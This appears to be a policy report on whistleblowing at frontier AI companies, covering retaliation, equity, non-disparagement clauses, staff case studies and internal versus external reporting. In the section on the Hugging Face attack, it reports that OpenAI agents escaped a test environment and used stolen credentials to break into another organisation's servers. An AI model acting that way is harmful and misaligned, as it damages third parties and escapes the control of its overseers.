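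OpenAI formally investigates misconduct, which includes retaliation, but not safety concerns. If an engineer reports a missing biological-weapons test and then complains of retaliation at work, OpenAI may treat the missing test as a safety concern and could therefore investigate it less thoroughly than the retaliation.

The investigators may still be too close to the decision. HR often takes part in the investigation and may have advised the manager on the transfer or approved it. The policy also doesn't expressly bar someone who supervised the accused manager and supported the transfer from helping to decide the outcome, though the conflict check should catch the most obvious cases.

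If the investigator finds retaliation, OpenAI may discipline or dismiss the person responsible. That might deter other managers, but it doesn't give the engineer their old job back. In its survey, the Future of Life Institute asked about concrete remedies such as compensation, reinstatement or a transfer, and about a documented procedure for retaliation claims. OpenAI selected only disciplinary consequences for people who retaliate.

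OpenAI may follow up with the reporter 30 to 45 days after some misconduct investigations close, to find out whether they need support or have suffered retaliation. This follow-up doesn't extend to AI safety concerns. It also comes early, so a manager could still retaliate long afterwards, in the annual review or the next round of bonuses.

Under the institute's standard, companies should actively monitor for retaliation for at least 12 months, which would usually cover a full cycle of reviews and pay decisions. All nine companies in its index scored zero on this measure. Monitoring needn't be elaborate. A compliance officer could compare a reporter's pay, rating and duties with those of similar colleagues after six months and again after a year. This could catch a gradual decline that the reporter might hesitate to call retaliation. If the reporter is anonymous, the company could only ask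 them about retaliation through the hotline's platform.

### How equity raises the cost of speaking

A skilled AI engineer who loses a job may find another quickly, but may not be able to replace the equity. AI companies pay many employees partly in shares or similar units that vest, or are earned gradually, often over several years. Suppose the engineer has a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years, and reports the missing test after two. If dismissed, the engineer would normally lose the unvested $2 million. If the engineer thinks reporting carries a 5% risk of dismissal, the expected loss is $100,000, not counting lost salary.

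A new employer may offer an engineer shares, but these may not match a grant that has grown in value since the engineer joined their previous company. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, similarly notes that most OpenAI staff are employed at will and could lose lucrative future payouts if dismissed.

Vested equity can also give the company influence over former employees. Staff at a private company can't sell their shares on a stock exchange and often have to wait for a sale that the company arranges or permits. An engineer with $2 million in vested shares may therefore be unable to use them to pay a lawyer. If the company controls who can take part in a sale, it can put financial pressure on people who have left.

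The engineer's colleagues usually hold equity too. If a report delays a major release, they may worry about the value of their shares and blame the person who reported, even if nobody in management retaliates.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements at the time contained non-disparagement clauses that barred former employees from criticizing the company for life. Those who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticized the company, could lose all their vested equity. The agreements also barred signers from revealing that the clause existed.

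One critical interview could therefore have cost the engineer their $2 million in vested shares. A non-disparagement clause can also cover much more than a confidentiality clause. The engineer could break it without revealing any secret, for example by saying they thought the company had rushed its safety work. Because the clause was secret, outsiders couldn't tell whether someone who left quietly had no concerns or couldn't afford to express them.

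After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. But a threat of this size can keep people silent even if the company never carries it out. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the clauses, and it removed the clauses from its standard exit papers.

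The release didn't settle complaints about OpenAI's other agreements. In a letter dated July 1, 2024, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, to take action against the company. The SEC forbids companies to impede people from contacting it about possible violations of securities law. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had done so in several ways:

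- Its non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, even though these contained violations.
- Employees had to give up payments that Congress had created to encourage people to report.

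The whistleblowers argued that the SEC should act even if OpenAI was already reforming, because companies would otherwise keep telling staff to observe a "code of silence". According to Transformer, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators.

On July 31, OpenAI told a group of US senators in a letter that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions for current and former employees. It had notified people in May and again in July. The company also said that its employee handbook now prohibited retaliation and made clear that staff could report to any government agency.

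OpenAI published its first Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. In the 2026 version, OpenAI states that employees are always free to report to an outside authority and "do not need to notify OpenAI in advance", which addresses the allegation about consent. For people who had already signed the old clauses, release from them was more important than these policies, because a former employee could hardly rely on a general welcome for criticism while their contract still put their shares at risk.

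### Non-disparagement clauses at other companies

A non-disparagement clause can make an internal channel less effective, even if it doesn't stop anyone from using it. If a company ignores an engineer's report, the engineer might leave and criticize the company publicly. A company that knows the clause prevents this has less reason to take the report seriously.

The Future of Life Institute scores companies on whether they explicitly state that such agreements can't prevent safety-related whistleblowing:

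| Company | What is known about its clauses | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publicly renounced them in severance agreements in July 2024 | 9 |
| OpenAI | Uses none, except in specific mutual agreements | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | Reported no changes to its whistleblowing policy since the previous year's survey | 9 |
| Meta | Has enforced one against a former director | 0 |

Besides protecting people who raise safety concerns, version 2.0 of Anthropic's RSP promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from disclosing that the clause existed, which addresses the kind of secrecy seen at OpenAI. A former Anthropic employee could then at least tell journalists and colleagues whether they had signed such a clause.

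OpenAI's exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticize the employee, could silence the people with the most to report, because a company and an employee are most likely to make such an agreement when settling a dispute. OpenAI also has confidentiality clauses that can limit public disclosure, though not internal reports or reports to regulators. The engineer could therefore tell the state attorney general about the missing test, but might breach a contract by telling a newspaper.

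Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, so its high score is based on the company's own survey answers. Outsiders can't check whether its contracts match those answers.

Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, formerly Facebook's director of global public policy, who signed it when she left and later published a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta took her to arbitration, a private alternative to court, and an emergency ruling forbade her to promote the book or disparage the company. She faces a penalty of $50,000 per breach. Her lawyer says he can't promote the book either. According to Transformer, at a public event in London in late 2025 she sealed her lips and gestured to her fellow speaker whenever the conversation came near Facebook.

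Wynn-Williams's case didn't begin with a breach of an AI safety framework, but it shows how quickly a company can use a non-disparagement agreement. Each critical remark could cost her $50,000. The Future of Life Institute considers the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but says that enforcing this agreement undermines it. Meta staff deciding whether to report a concern are likely to give more weight to what happened to her than to the policy's wording.

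### Whether lower costs lead to more reports

There is good evidence from other workplaces that people report more when they have less to lose from retaliation. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits. Higher benefits make dismissal less costly without changing how dangerous a workplace is, so a resulting rise in complaints suggests that fear of losing their jobs had kept workers quiet.

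The researchers found that workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator after benefits rose. The number of violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the additional complaints were justified. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, as measured by weaker employee relations, internal controls and monitoring. These were complaints to a regulator, so the study doesn't directly show that people would use an internal channel more.

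Legal protection can also make workplaces safer. Johnson and colleagues studied a rule that forbids employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. American courts had adopted the rule in 15 states by 1980 and in 42 by 1990. The researchers compared changes in injury rates in states that adopted it with changes elsewhere over the same period.

Adopting the rule reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11–13%. The effect appeared within a year and lasted several years. Fatal injury rates in the United States fell by 41% between 1980 and 1994, and the researchers estimate that the spread of the rule explains about 14% of that decline. Employers also complied better with safety regulations, which supports the idea that they removed hazards because workers could now complain. But the rule covered compensation claims as well as whistleblowing, so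 people speaking up may not account for the whole improvement.

Protection worked less well when employers had little to lose by ignoring it. Under the court-made rule, workers could sue for punitive damages, which can be very large. Anti-retaliation statutes had weaker effects on average, but reduced injuries more in states with higher penalties. This is reason to doubt that an internal pledge with no stated remedy will change much. It also suggests that California's civil penalty of up to $10,000 matters less to a frontier developer than the possibility of paying an engineer damages for lost equity.

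The court-made rule reduced injuries substantially more at unionized employers, probably because unions tell workers their rights and help them file claims. Few AI engineers belong to a union, so they may need independent legal advice to benefit as much from their protections.

An AI company could let a reporter's equity keep vesting while it investigates a retaliation complaint, and restore any lost shares if it finds that retaliation occurred. This would do more for the engineer with $2 million in unvested shares than higher unemployment benefits, which would make almost no difference. If the company wrote both promises into the equity agreement, the engineer would not have to persuade a court that a staff policy is a contract.

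## Cases of AI staff raising concerns internally

Several AI workers have said publicly that they raised a safety or security concern inside their company and failed to persuade it. Most of them also lost their jobs. No public account shows any of them filing a formal report of noncompliance with a safety framework. Instead, they wrote memos, argued with managers or spoke to executives they knew. Their cases are still the best available evidence of where internal concerns stall and what companies and employees disagree about afterwards.

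### A model tested without approval

The real case closest to the engineer's missing test happened in 2022, when Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India as part of a new version of its search engine, Bing, before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the model. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2024) to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft first denied the test and then admitted it, after a former OpenAI employee blew the whistle and the press covered the story.

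Anyone with access to the records could easily check the allegation by comparing the date of the test with the date of the approval, without having to show that GPT-4 was dangerous. But outsiders had no access, so a flat denial could stand until someone with inside knowledge contradicted it.

The senators' letter describes how the public found out, but it doesn't mention anyone raising the matter inside OpenAI at the time. An employee who wanted to raise it would have had no published framework to cite, because OpenAI didn't issue its first Preparedness Framework until December 2023. OpenAI's investigators could also hardly have questioned or disciplined the Microsoft staff who ran the test. In 2024 the senators were still asking which models needed the safety board's approval and how the board reached its decisions. They also asked for a list of every time an OpenAI product had bypassed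 safety protocols.

According to the Office of Senator Warren, OpenAI employees seemed to raise safety concerns publicly only after a product was out. The senators' example was GPT-4o, released in May 2024. An executive resigned after the release, complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and another former employee described the safety work as "rushed and not very solid". Either may have objected internally before the launch, when more testing was still possible, but the public learns of such an objection only if the person later talks about it.

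### Taking a concern to the top

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems more capable than people. He wrote a memo about the company's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, relays his account of what followed. Human resources told him that worrying about espionage by the Chinese Communist Party was racist and unconstructive, and gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says that interviewers had first asked him about his views on safety, the superalignment team's loyalty to the company and what he did when the board removed Altman in November 2023. He also says the company told him the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned.

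OpenAI told the *New York Times* in July 2024 that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his departure. By Aschenbrenner's account, the company said it fired him for leaking. He had sent a safety planning document to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive. The two sides disagree about why OpenAI fired him, and the answer depends on what a few people said in private meetings.

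The warning matters even if the leak was the reason for the dismissal. A board exists partly to check management, and it can't do that if employees are punished for writing to it. OpenAI introduced its hotline only in the spring of 2024, after he wrote the memo. The company now lists a board member or committee among the recipients of reports, so an employee who sent the same memo today could more easily argue that it was a protected report and that the warning was retaliation.

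Alex Turner also took his concerns to the leadership of his company, Google DeepMind, and got no response. He writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that his objections began in 2025, when Google removed its promises not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement and then said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner pointed out the contradiction in an internal channel, where many colleagues said they were disappointed.

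In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models, which would rule out any contractual ban on autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Turner, then a research scientist at Google, wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees gave it a first review, but the senior staff never replied. Turner also had lunch with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, hoping that Dean would threaten to resign. A few weeks after Turner submitted the proposal, Google signed a deal with the Pentagon. He learned of it from a Signal group chat and left the company on June 9.

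This is one side of the story, and parts of it are guesswork. Turner infers from the weakness of the reported contract terms that Dean made no threat. He acknowledges that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. The policy staff may have read the proposal and rejected it for reasons they never gave Turner.

Turner complained that Google had abandoned older promises, including one that Hassabis, Dean and others made in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He did not allege a breach of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Since Google had already rewritten its principles, a channel limited to reports of noncompliance would probably not have covered his complaint. Anonymity wouldn't have helped him either, because he acted under his own name. He needed a deadline for an answer and someone required to give reasons.

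### A supervisor who disagreed

Staff raise most concerns with a manager first, and Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI describes a case in which the manager disagreed. Kim was an early hire in 2024 and rose to a leadership position within months. He says he complained repeatedly that xAI failed to prioritize safety, above all in its chatbot, Grok. According to the complaint he filed in a California court in June 2026, Elon Musk expected the company to put proper safety testing in place, but Kim's supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored those instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed.

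Kim says that Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on AI safety. If so, Ba, his supervisor, prevented the only step that would have brought their dispute to more senior people. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to questions about the suit, Claims Journal reported, so at that point only Kim's version was public. The court's main questions will likely be why Ba dismissed Kim and who chose the date. An email arranging the dismissal weeks before anyone scheduled the presentation would weaken Kim's case considerably.

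Kim says he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The focus on illegality helps him because California's older whistleblower statute covers only reports of violations of law, and SB 53 took effect more than three months after his dismissal. But a prediction that a company will break the law is less specific than a report that it has done so. xAI had published its Risk Management Framework only the month before he was fired, and the published account of the suit mentions no breach of it.

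Kim could also have gone to xAI's other internal recipients, who at least didn't work for Ba alone.

### Three dismissals after the Hugging Face attack

The most prominent recent dispute arose from incidents in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked other organizations' computers. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company revealed in July 2026 that a swarm of agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack, and they published a report in late August.

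On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for METR; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team. The company said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

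A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny leaking to the press and say they acted within the company's working norms. Together with their posts on social media, which Huo and Forlini quote, the letter gives this picture:

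| Employee | Reason the employee reports being given | The employee's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | Senior people supported the work, he checked in with his managers, and he removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
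| Wang | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and IT did not remove it when she asked |

OpenAI disputes the implication, saying in a statement quoted by ABC News that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Huo that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. In a memo to staff, a research leader wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations. OpenAI has not said publicly which documents or messages were involved. It may have good reasons, such as the privacy of the people concerned, but outsiders cannot judge its account without those details.

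Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have sent METR something that a written rule prohibited, at a time when colleagues did the same and nobody objected. That would fit the complaint in the letter by Korbak and colleagues that conduct "considered normal last month" now seems to be grounds for dismissal. The most informative evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material with METR. If it dismissed only the outspoken ones, its explanation would look weak. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), all three had been posting regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. This proves little by itself, because many safety researchers do the same.

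None of the three describes filing a formal report before the dismissal. They raised their concerns in the course of their work. Balesni, for instance, was trying to get companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't monitor, and says he discussed this with executives and board members. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy protects people who report to the company or to public authorities, and METR, an outside evaluator, is neither. Someone who tells an outside evaluator too much therefore has to argue that the conversation was part of the job. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. A written rule would also have made their own case much easier to settle.

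Wang says the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own, and that she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access. If her account is complete, OpenAI dismissed her partly over a mistake she had reported herself, which would give other employees good reason to keep quiet about theirs. The company's reference to repeated violations suggests that it considers her account incomplete.

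The letter also shows how hard it is to answer an accusation that nobody has formally made. Korbak and colleagues mention rumors about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. OpenAI could have put its allegations on record, without publishing anything confidential, by giving written reasons to the employees and to a board committee.

### Breaches that Anthropic disclosed

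This survey should also include cases in which someone noticed a problem and the company corrected it. Anthropic disclosed late evaluations and weak testing methods in October 2024, but it credits its own review, rather than a staff member's report, with finding them. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces the company's statement that it "reviewed how well we adhered to the framework".

By May 2024, some months before that disclosure, Anthropic staff could already report noncompliance anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The reviewers may have learned of one of the shortfalls from an employee; Anthropic's description leaves this open. A routine review easily reveals late evaluations, but it is less likely to reveal that a manager told testers to stop early.

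The 11-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers was far more serious. Constantin reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to the model without the classifiers. Someone presumably noticed the gap before it ended, but there is no known account of a staff report leading to the correction. If one did, it would be the clearest success for an internal channel at any AI company, and Anthropic could disclose it without naming anyone.

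Many of those 50,000 people accessed the model through outside vendors. One of them might have noticed the model answering a question about pathogens that the public version refused to answer. Anthropic's reporting clause covers "Anthropic staff", so it is doubtful that this person could have used the channel or would have known it existed.

Companies choose what to disclose and may prefer problems they have already fixed. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was pleasantly surprised by how many unflattering facts Anthropic published in August 2026, including some it did not have to reveal. His praise was conditional on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it". Only people with access to the full report, such as some employees, can check for such omissions, and even they can't always do so.

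### Comparing the cases

| Case | Concern | Internal route | Recipient | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Test without the safety board's approval | Unknown | Unknown | Microsoft denied the test, then admitted it |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Weak security | Memo | Board | A warning, by his account, and later dismissal, for which OpenAI gives another reason |
| Turner, Google DeepMind | Military use without restrictions | Internal post, written proposal, conversation | Colleagues, Hassabis, Dean | No answer from senior policy staff, and he resigned |
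| Kim, xAI | Neglect of safety in Grok | Complaints at work | Supervisor | Dismissal and a lawsuit |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI | Monitoring of models, work with outside evaluators | Ordinary work | Managers, executives, directors | Dismissal, which OpenAI attributes to mishandled information |
| Anthropic's disclosures | Late and weak evaluations, classifiers not running | Company review in 2024, unknown for the classifiers | Unknown | Anthropic disclosed the problems |

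In the five cases that came to light through staff, no one is known to have used a hotline or a compliance procedure. This has innocent explanations. OpenAI's hotline did not exist when Aschenbrenner wrote his memo, and Turner could write directly to Hassabis. Senior or well-connected employees, whose departures make news, also need a formal channel less than a junior engineer does.

None of the five clearly concerned a breach of a published safety framework either. The test in India came closest, but it broke an approval process that predated OpenAI's framework. Only Anthropic's disclosures involve a framework, and a review found the 2024 shortfalls. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the procedures that Anthropic and OpenAI now publish for reporting noncompliance work. The disputes involving Aschenbrenner and Korbak, which some people cite as proof that such channels are useless,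 didn't go through one.

The outcomes don't follow a clear pattern by recipient. Employees took concerns to a board, a chief executive and a direct supervisor, and by the employees' accounts none of these recipients resolved the matter. These cases don't show that the choice of recipient makes no difference, because the concerns themselves varied so much. Turner wanted Google to change a major contract, which was a far larger request than running one missing test, something a supervisor can agree to in an afternoon.

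No public account of these cases describes someone independent of the decision investigating the concern and giving the employee a finding. If an independent investigator had established in writing whether Aschenbrenner's security complaint was right, he and OpenAI might still have disagreed about his dismissal, but they would have had one less point in dispute. Only in the India case did a company change its account of the facts, partly because of press scrutiny.

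In the disputes at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner, Korbak and Balesni all say that the company objected to what they had shared with outside researchers, and Aschenbrenner and Balesni say they had removed the sensitive parts first. Safety researchers routinely seek comments from people at other organizations, so many of them have probably sent a document that someone could later call a leak. A company that wants to punish a critic can look for such a document, and outsiders can't distinguish this from a response to a genuine leak.

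### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

In all four cases where the outcome for the employees is known, they resigned or were dismissed. These cases don't show that raising a concern at an AI company usually ends badly, because concerns that are resolved internally rarely become public. If an engineer reports a missing test and the team then runs it, the company has no reason to announce this, and the engineer has no grievance to publicize.

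A numerical example shows how much publicly known cases can overstate the rate of bad handling. Suppose staff make 100 reports and companies handle 20 of them badly. Suppose also that 30% of the badly handled reports become public, compared with 1% of the others. On average, the public would hear of 6 badly handled reports and 0.8 others. Companies would have handled about 88% of the publicly known reports badly, compared with 20% of all reports.

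More generally, let *f* be the true share of reports that companies handle badly, and let *r* be how many times likelier a failure is to become public than a success. The share of failures among public cases is then

*fr* / (*fr* + 1 − *f*).

With *r* = 30, failures make up 61% of public cases if companies mishandle 5% of all reports, 88% if they mishandle 20%, and 97% if they mishandle 50%. If the cases are independent, the chance that four public cases would all be failures is about 14%, 61% and 88% respectively. Four failures are therefore only about 1.4 times as likely at a 50% rate as at a 20% rate, which is very weak evidence for the higher rate over the lower one. Nobody knows the real value of *r*.

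Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a typical sequence in which a company first supports a safety or ethics team, then loses enthusiasm as commercial pressure grows, and gradually takes away the team's resources. Some of the idealistic employees then speak out, to a reporter or in an open letter. Teams that keep their support don't reach that stage, so their internal arguments stay private.

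An older case from another field also shows how a concern can become public when a company ignores internal complaints. The Future of Life Institute recounts that an Alibaba employee accused her manager and a client of sexual assault in 2021, and posted the accusation publicly after the company ignored her internal complaints. The post spread widely, and Alibaba fired the manager. It later dismissed the employee too, for allegedly spreading false information.

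Failures can also stay hidden, which makes the bias harder to correct. An employee whose report is ignored may keep the job and say nothing. Others settle a dispute and sign an agreement not to discuss it, and until 2024 former OpenAI staff risked their equity by criticizing the company. Retaliation short of dismissal, such as a poor review, seldom makes the news. If enough failures stay hidden in these ways, *r* could be much lower than 30, and the known cases would be better evidence of the true rate than the example suggests.

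Some failures become public only after a long delay. The Future of Life Institute's record of publicly known incidents up to November 2025 lists one for xAI, a leak about a project that asked more than 200 employees to record their faces and conversations to train Grok. Kim had lost his job two months before that cutoff but did not sue until the following June. The Institute found no new whistleblower or retaliation incidents since the summer at OpenAI or Anthropic, and none at all at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. A clean record may mean that staff have nothing to complain about, that the company resolves complaints well, or that people are too frightened to talk.

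Calculating a failure rate would require the number of reports each company received and the outcome of each one. In 2024, the Office of Senator Warren asked OpenAI for roughly this information, and also asked whether any employees who used the hotline had been penalized. Even complete figures could mislead, because a company could improve its rate by persuading staff to file more trivial reports. An outside reviewer could reduce that problem by sampling the files and separately judging reports that alleged a serious breach, such as a skipped test or a concealed result.

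## Reporting internally first or going outside at once

Most of the employees in those disputes tried to persuade someone inside the company before the public heard about the problem. A reporting policy can require employees to report internally first, recommend it or leave the choice to them. The engineer whose model ships in a week may have time for only one serious attempt, so where they report first may decide whether anyone runs the missing test.

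### Three possible rules

The strictest rule requires an internal report before any external one. The Association of Corporate Counsel and 270 in-house lawyers urged the SEC to adopt this rule when the agency was planning to pay for tips about securities violations, according to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals. Advocates for whistleblowers answered that executives would use the delay to hide the problem.

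A second rule encourages internal reports but leaves people free to go to an authority at any time. The SEC uses a version of this rule. It pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the money it collects in successful cases with sanctions above $1 million. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), whistleblowers don't have to report internally to qualify, but doing so can raise the award. Waiting too long for the company to respond is risky, because the SEC reduced eight awards that fiscal year for unreasonable delay.

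Under a third rule, the company promotes both routes equally. Its policy might list the state attorney general's hotline number beside the company's own, with no stated preference. The engineer is just as free to report externally under the second rule, but may expect managers to resent it after reading that the company strongly prefers internal reports.

All three rules concern reports to authorities. Stricter conditions usually apply to disclosures to the press. In its appendix for the European Union, OpenAI explains that the law may protect public disclosure only in limited circumstances, such as when an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time, or when the employee reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that someone may destroy the evidence.

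### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

OpenAI follows the second rule. It "strongly" encourages internal reports, but staff are always free to go to an outside authority without telling the company first. OpenAI promises not to retaliate against staff who do so in good faith. The authorities it lists include regulators, law enforcement and Congress. It also names the California attorney general's hotline as a place to report violations of SB 53 or "potentially catastrophic safety issues". An engineer there could therefore tell the attorney general about a release that seems lawful but extremely dangerous. Journalists are not outside authorities, and the policy lists media leaks as misconduct.

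Anthropic described its protection for external reporting in a company survey, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). As worded, the protection covers only reports of "potential violations of law". For those reports, Anthropic also follows the second rule, and the engineer doesn't have to be right about the law because the violation need only be "potential".

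This leaves a gap for breaches of the RSP that are not illegal. Suppose Anthropic shared an unredacted Risk Report with 150 employees instead of the 200 that the RSP requires. If its framework for complying with SB 53 contains no such rule, the company has broken a promise but probably not a law. An employee could report this through the RSP channel. AIWI noted that Anthropic's first published noncompliance policy treats such internal reports as legally protected from retaliation, though AIWI was unsure of the legal basis. The policy makes no such promise to an employee who takes the same complaint to the attorney general.

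California law doesn't fill this gap. Its general whistleblower statute, which the AI policy group Encode quotes in *Whistleblower Protections*, covers only suspected violations of law. When no violation is involved, SB 53 protects only reports of catastrophic danger. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would address safety concerns that fall outside existing statutes, but Congress had not passed it as of AIWI's January 2026 review.

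An authority can use information about conduct that it can't punish, which weakens the defense of Anthropic's limit that an attorney general can't enforce a voluntary promise. The authority might ask the company whether the missing readers would have spotted an error, or check whether the company had publicly claimed to follow its policy in full, which could be a false statement. OpenAI's broader wording is better for this reason, and Anthropic could adopt it by replacing "violations of law" with "safety concerns".

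### The case for reporting internally first

Experts generally favor reporting inside the company first, according to an EBSCO reference article. The exceptions it lists are immediate danger and cases where a warning would let the employer remove or hide evidence. The argument for reporting internally first depends on four premises, each of which is stronger for some reports than for others.

Speed is the most obvious advantage of reporting internally first. Only the company can run the test before the release, and an executive who agrees with the engineer can order it the same afternoon. A regulator first has to notice the report among many others. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal year 2025, of which two people sent about 12,000. But the internal route is faster only if someone at the company acts. OpenAI sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, so under a strict internal-first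 rule the model could ship while the engineer was still waiting for permission to go outside. A company that wants people to report internally first should set a deadline for its response, and a short one when a release is near.

Colleagues also have context that an official lacks. They may know that an outside tester ran the test, or that a newer test replaced it. OpenAI gives this as its reason for preferring ordinary discussion. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Reporting Internally & Being Retaliated Against at Work* also advises that taking a thoughtful case to the relevant manager can often have a bigger impact. However, an authority can ask the company for missing context. The need for context is a reason to hear the company's explanation before reaching a conclusion, which an investigator can do whether the employee reports internally or externally first.

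The third premise is that internal reports protect secrets that could leak from a government office, such as the details of a biological-weapons test. This is a serious reason to report internally first when the report depends on such details. The engineer with the missing test can avoid most of the problem by reporting only which test the framework requires and that the results folder is empty. The premise is also a much stronger argument against going to newspapers than against going to authorities, which routinely handle confidential files.

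Finally, internal review can remove false alarms. Suppose staff have 100 concerns, of which 30 are correct. The company clears up 60 of the 70 mistaken ones and fixes 20 of the 30 real problems. If the staff whose concerns remain all go to an authority, it receives 20 reports instead of 100, and 50% of them are correct instead of 30%. The authority can investigate each one more thoroughly.

That calculation holds only if people whose valid concerns the company rejected still report them to the authority. Some will have lost access to the evidence, and others will have concluded from the first attempt that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. If eight of the ten people with valid concerns give up, the internal review makes the authority's job harder, because only two of the 12 reports it receives are correct.

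### The case for telling an authority at the same time

An employee who reports to the company and an authority at the same time doesn't have to trust either alone. This is most useful when the people who would receive the internal report made the decision being reported. AIWI suggests that insiders ask how likely it is that senior management doesn't know about the issue, and whether the report fits the leadership's commercial aims. Executives would probably want to hear that an evaluator forgot to run a safety test. But if the executives chose to skip the test so they could launch before a competitor, all they would learn from an internal report is that someone has noticed.

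An internal report can still be useful when there is a conflict of interest, because the company may offer a recipient who took no part in the decision. Even a conflicted executive may run the skipped test once it becomes clear that others will find out it was skipped. Telling that executive that an authority already knows might help, but it would also make the dispute more hostile.

Early external reports can also preserve evidence. The SEC encourages prompt reporting partly because evidence can become harder to get. Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer quoted by SHRM, asked why someone defrauding investors should get a warning before anyone turns them in. In the engineer's case, a warned manager might run a hurried version of the test and put its results in the folder. Some testing is better than none, but the late results could hide the fact that executives approved the release without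 any.

The risk that someone will destroy evidence depends on the type of evidence. Central logs record when someone created a file, and a manager who altered them to hide an embarrassing omission would be doing something much worse than the omission itself. A private conversation in which a manager told testers to stop early leaves no such record, and witnesses can coordinate their accounts. An authority's first call to the company also alerts everyone involved, so an external report protects evidence only if the authority secures it before asking questions.

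#### Digital Realty v. Somers

The third reason is that some American laws protect employees only once they report to the government. In *Supreme Court Interprets Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018), Vanatko, a lawyer at the research service of the US Congress, explains the leading case. Somers reported suspected securities violations to senior management at Digital Realty, but not to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). He claimed protection from retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law of 2010.

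The Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously. It held that it had to follow the act's definition of a whistleblower as someone who gives information about a violation "to the Commission". Somers had argued that another part of the act protects disclosures covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which include internal ones. The Court replied that this part still had a purpose under that definition, because it protects people who report both internally and to the SEC and then suffer retaliation for the internal report.

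An employee who reports only internally can still use Sarbanes-Oxley, but its remedies are weaker than Dodd-Frank's. Vanatko explains that Dodd-Frank lets people sue directly in federal court, gives them longer to do so and doubles their back pay. The SEC can also take legal action against an employer that retaliates against someone who reported to the SEC, according to its *Whistleblower Protections* (2024). The law firm Outten & Golden therefore notes that a lawyer may in some cases recommend reporting to the company and the SEC at the same time.

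The decision may have harmed internal channels, even though the US Chamber of Commerce supported the narrow reading. Whistleblower Network News' *Internal Whistleblowers Make up Over 90% of Corporate Retaliation Cases* quotes Allison Herren Lee, a former SEC commissioner who now works at Kohn's law firm. She argues that the decision created a "perverse incentive" to sidestep a company's own efforts to fix a problem.

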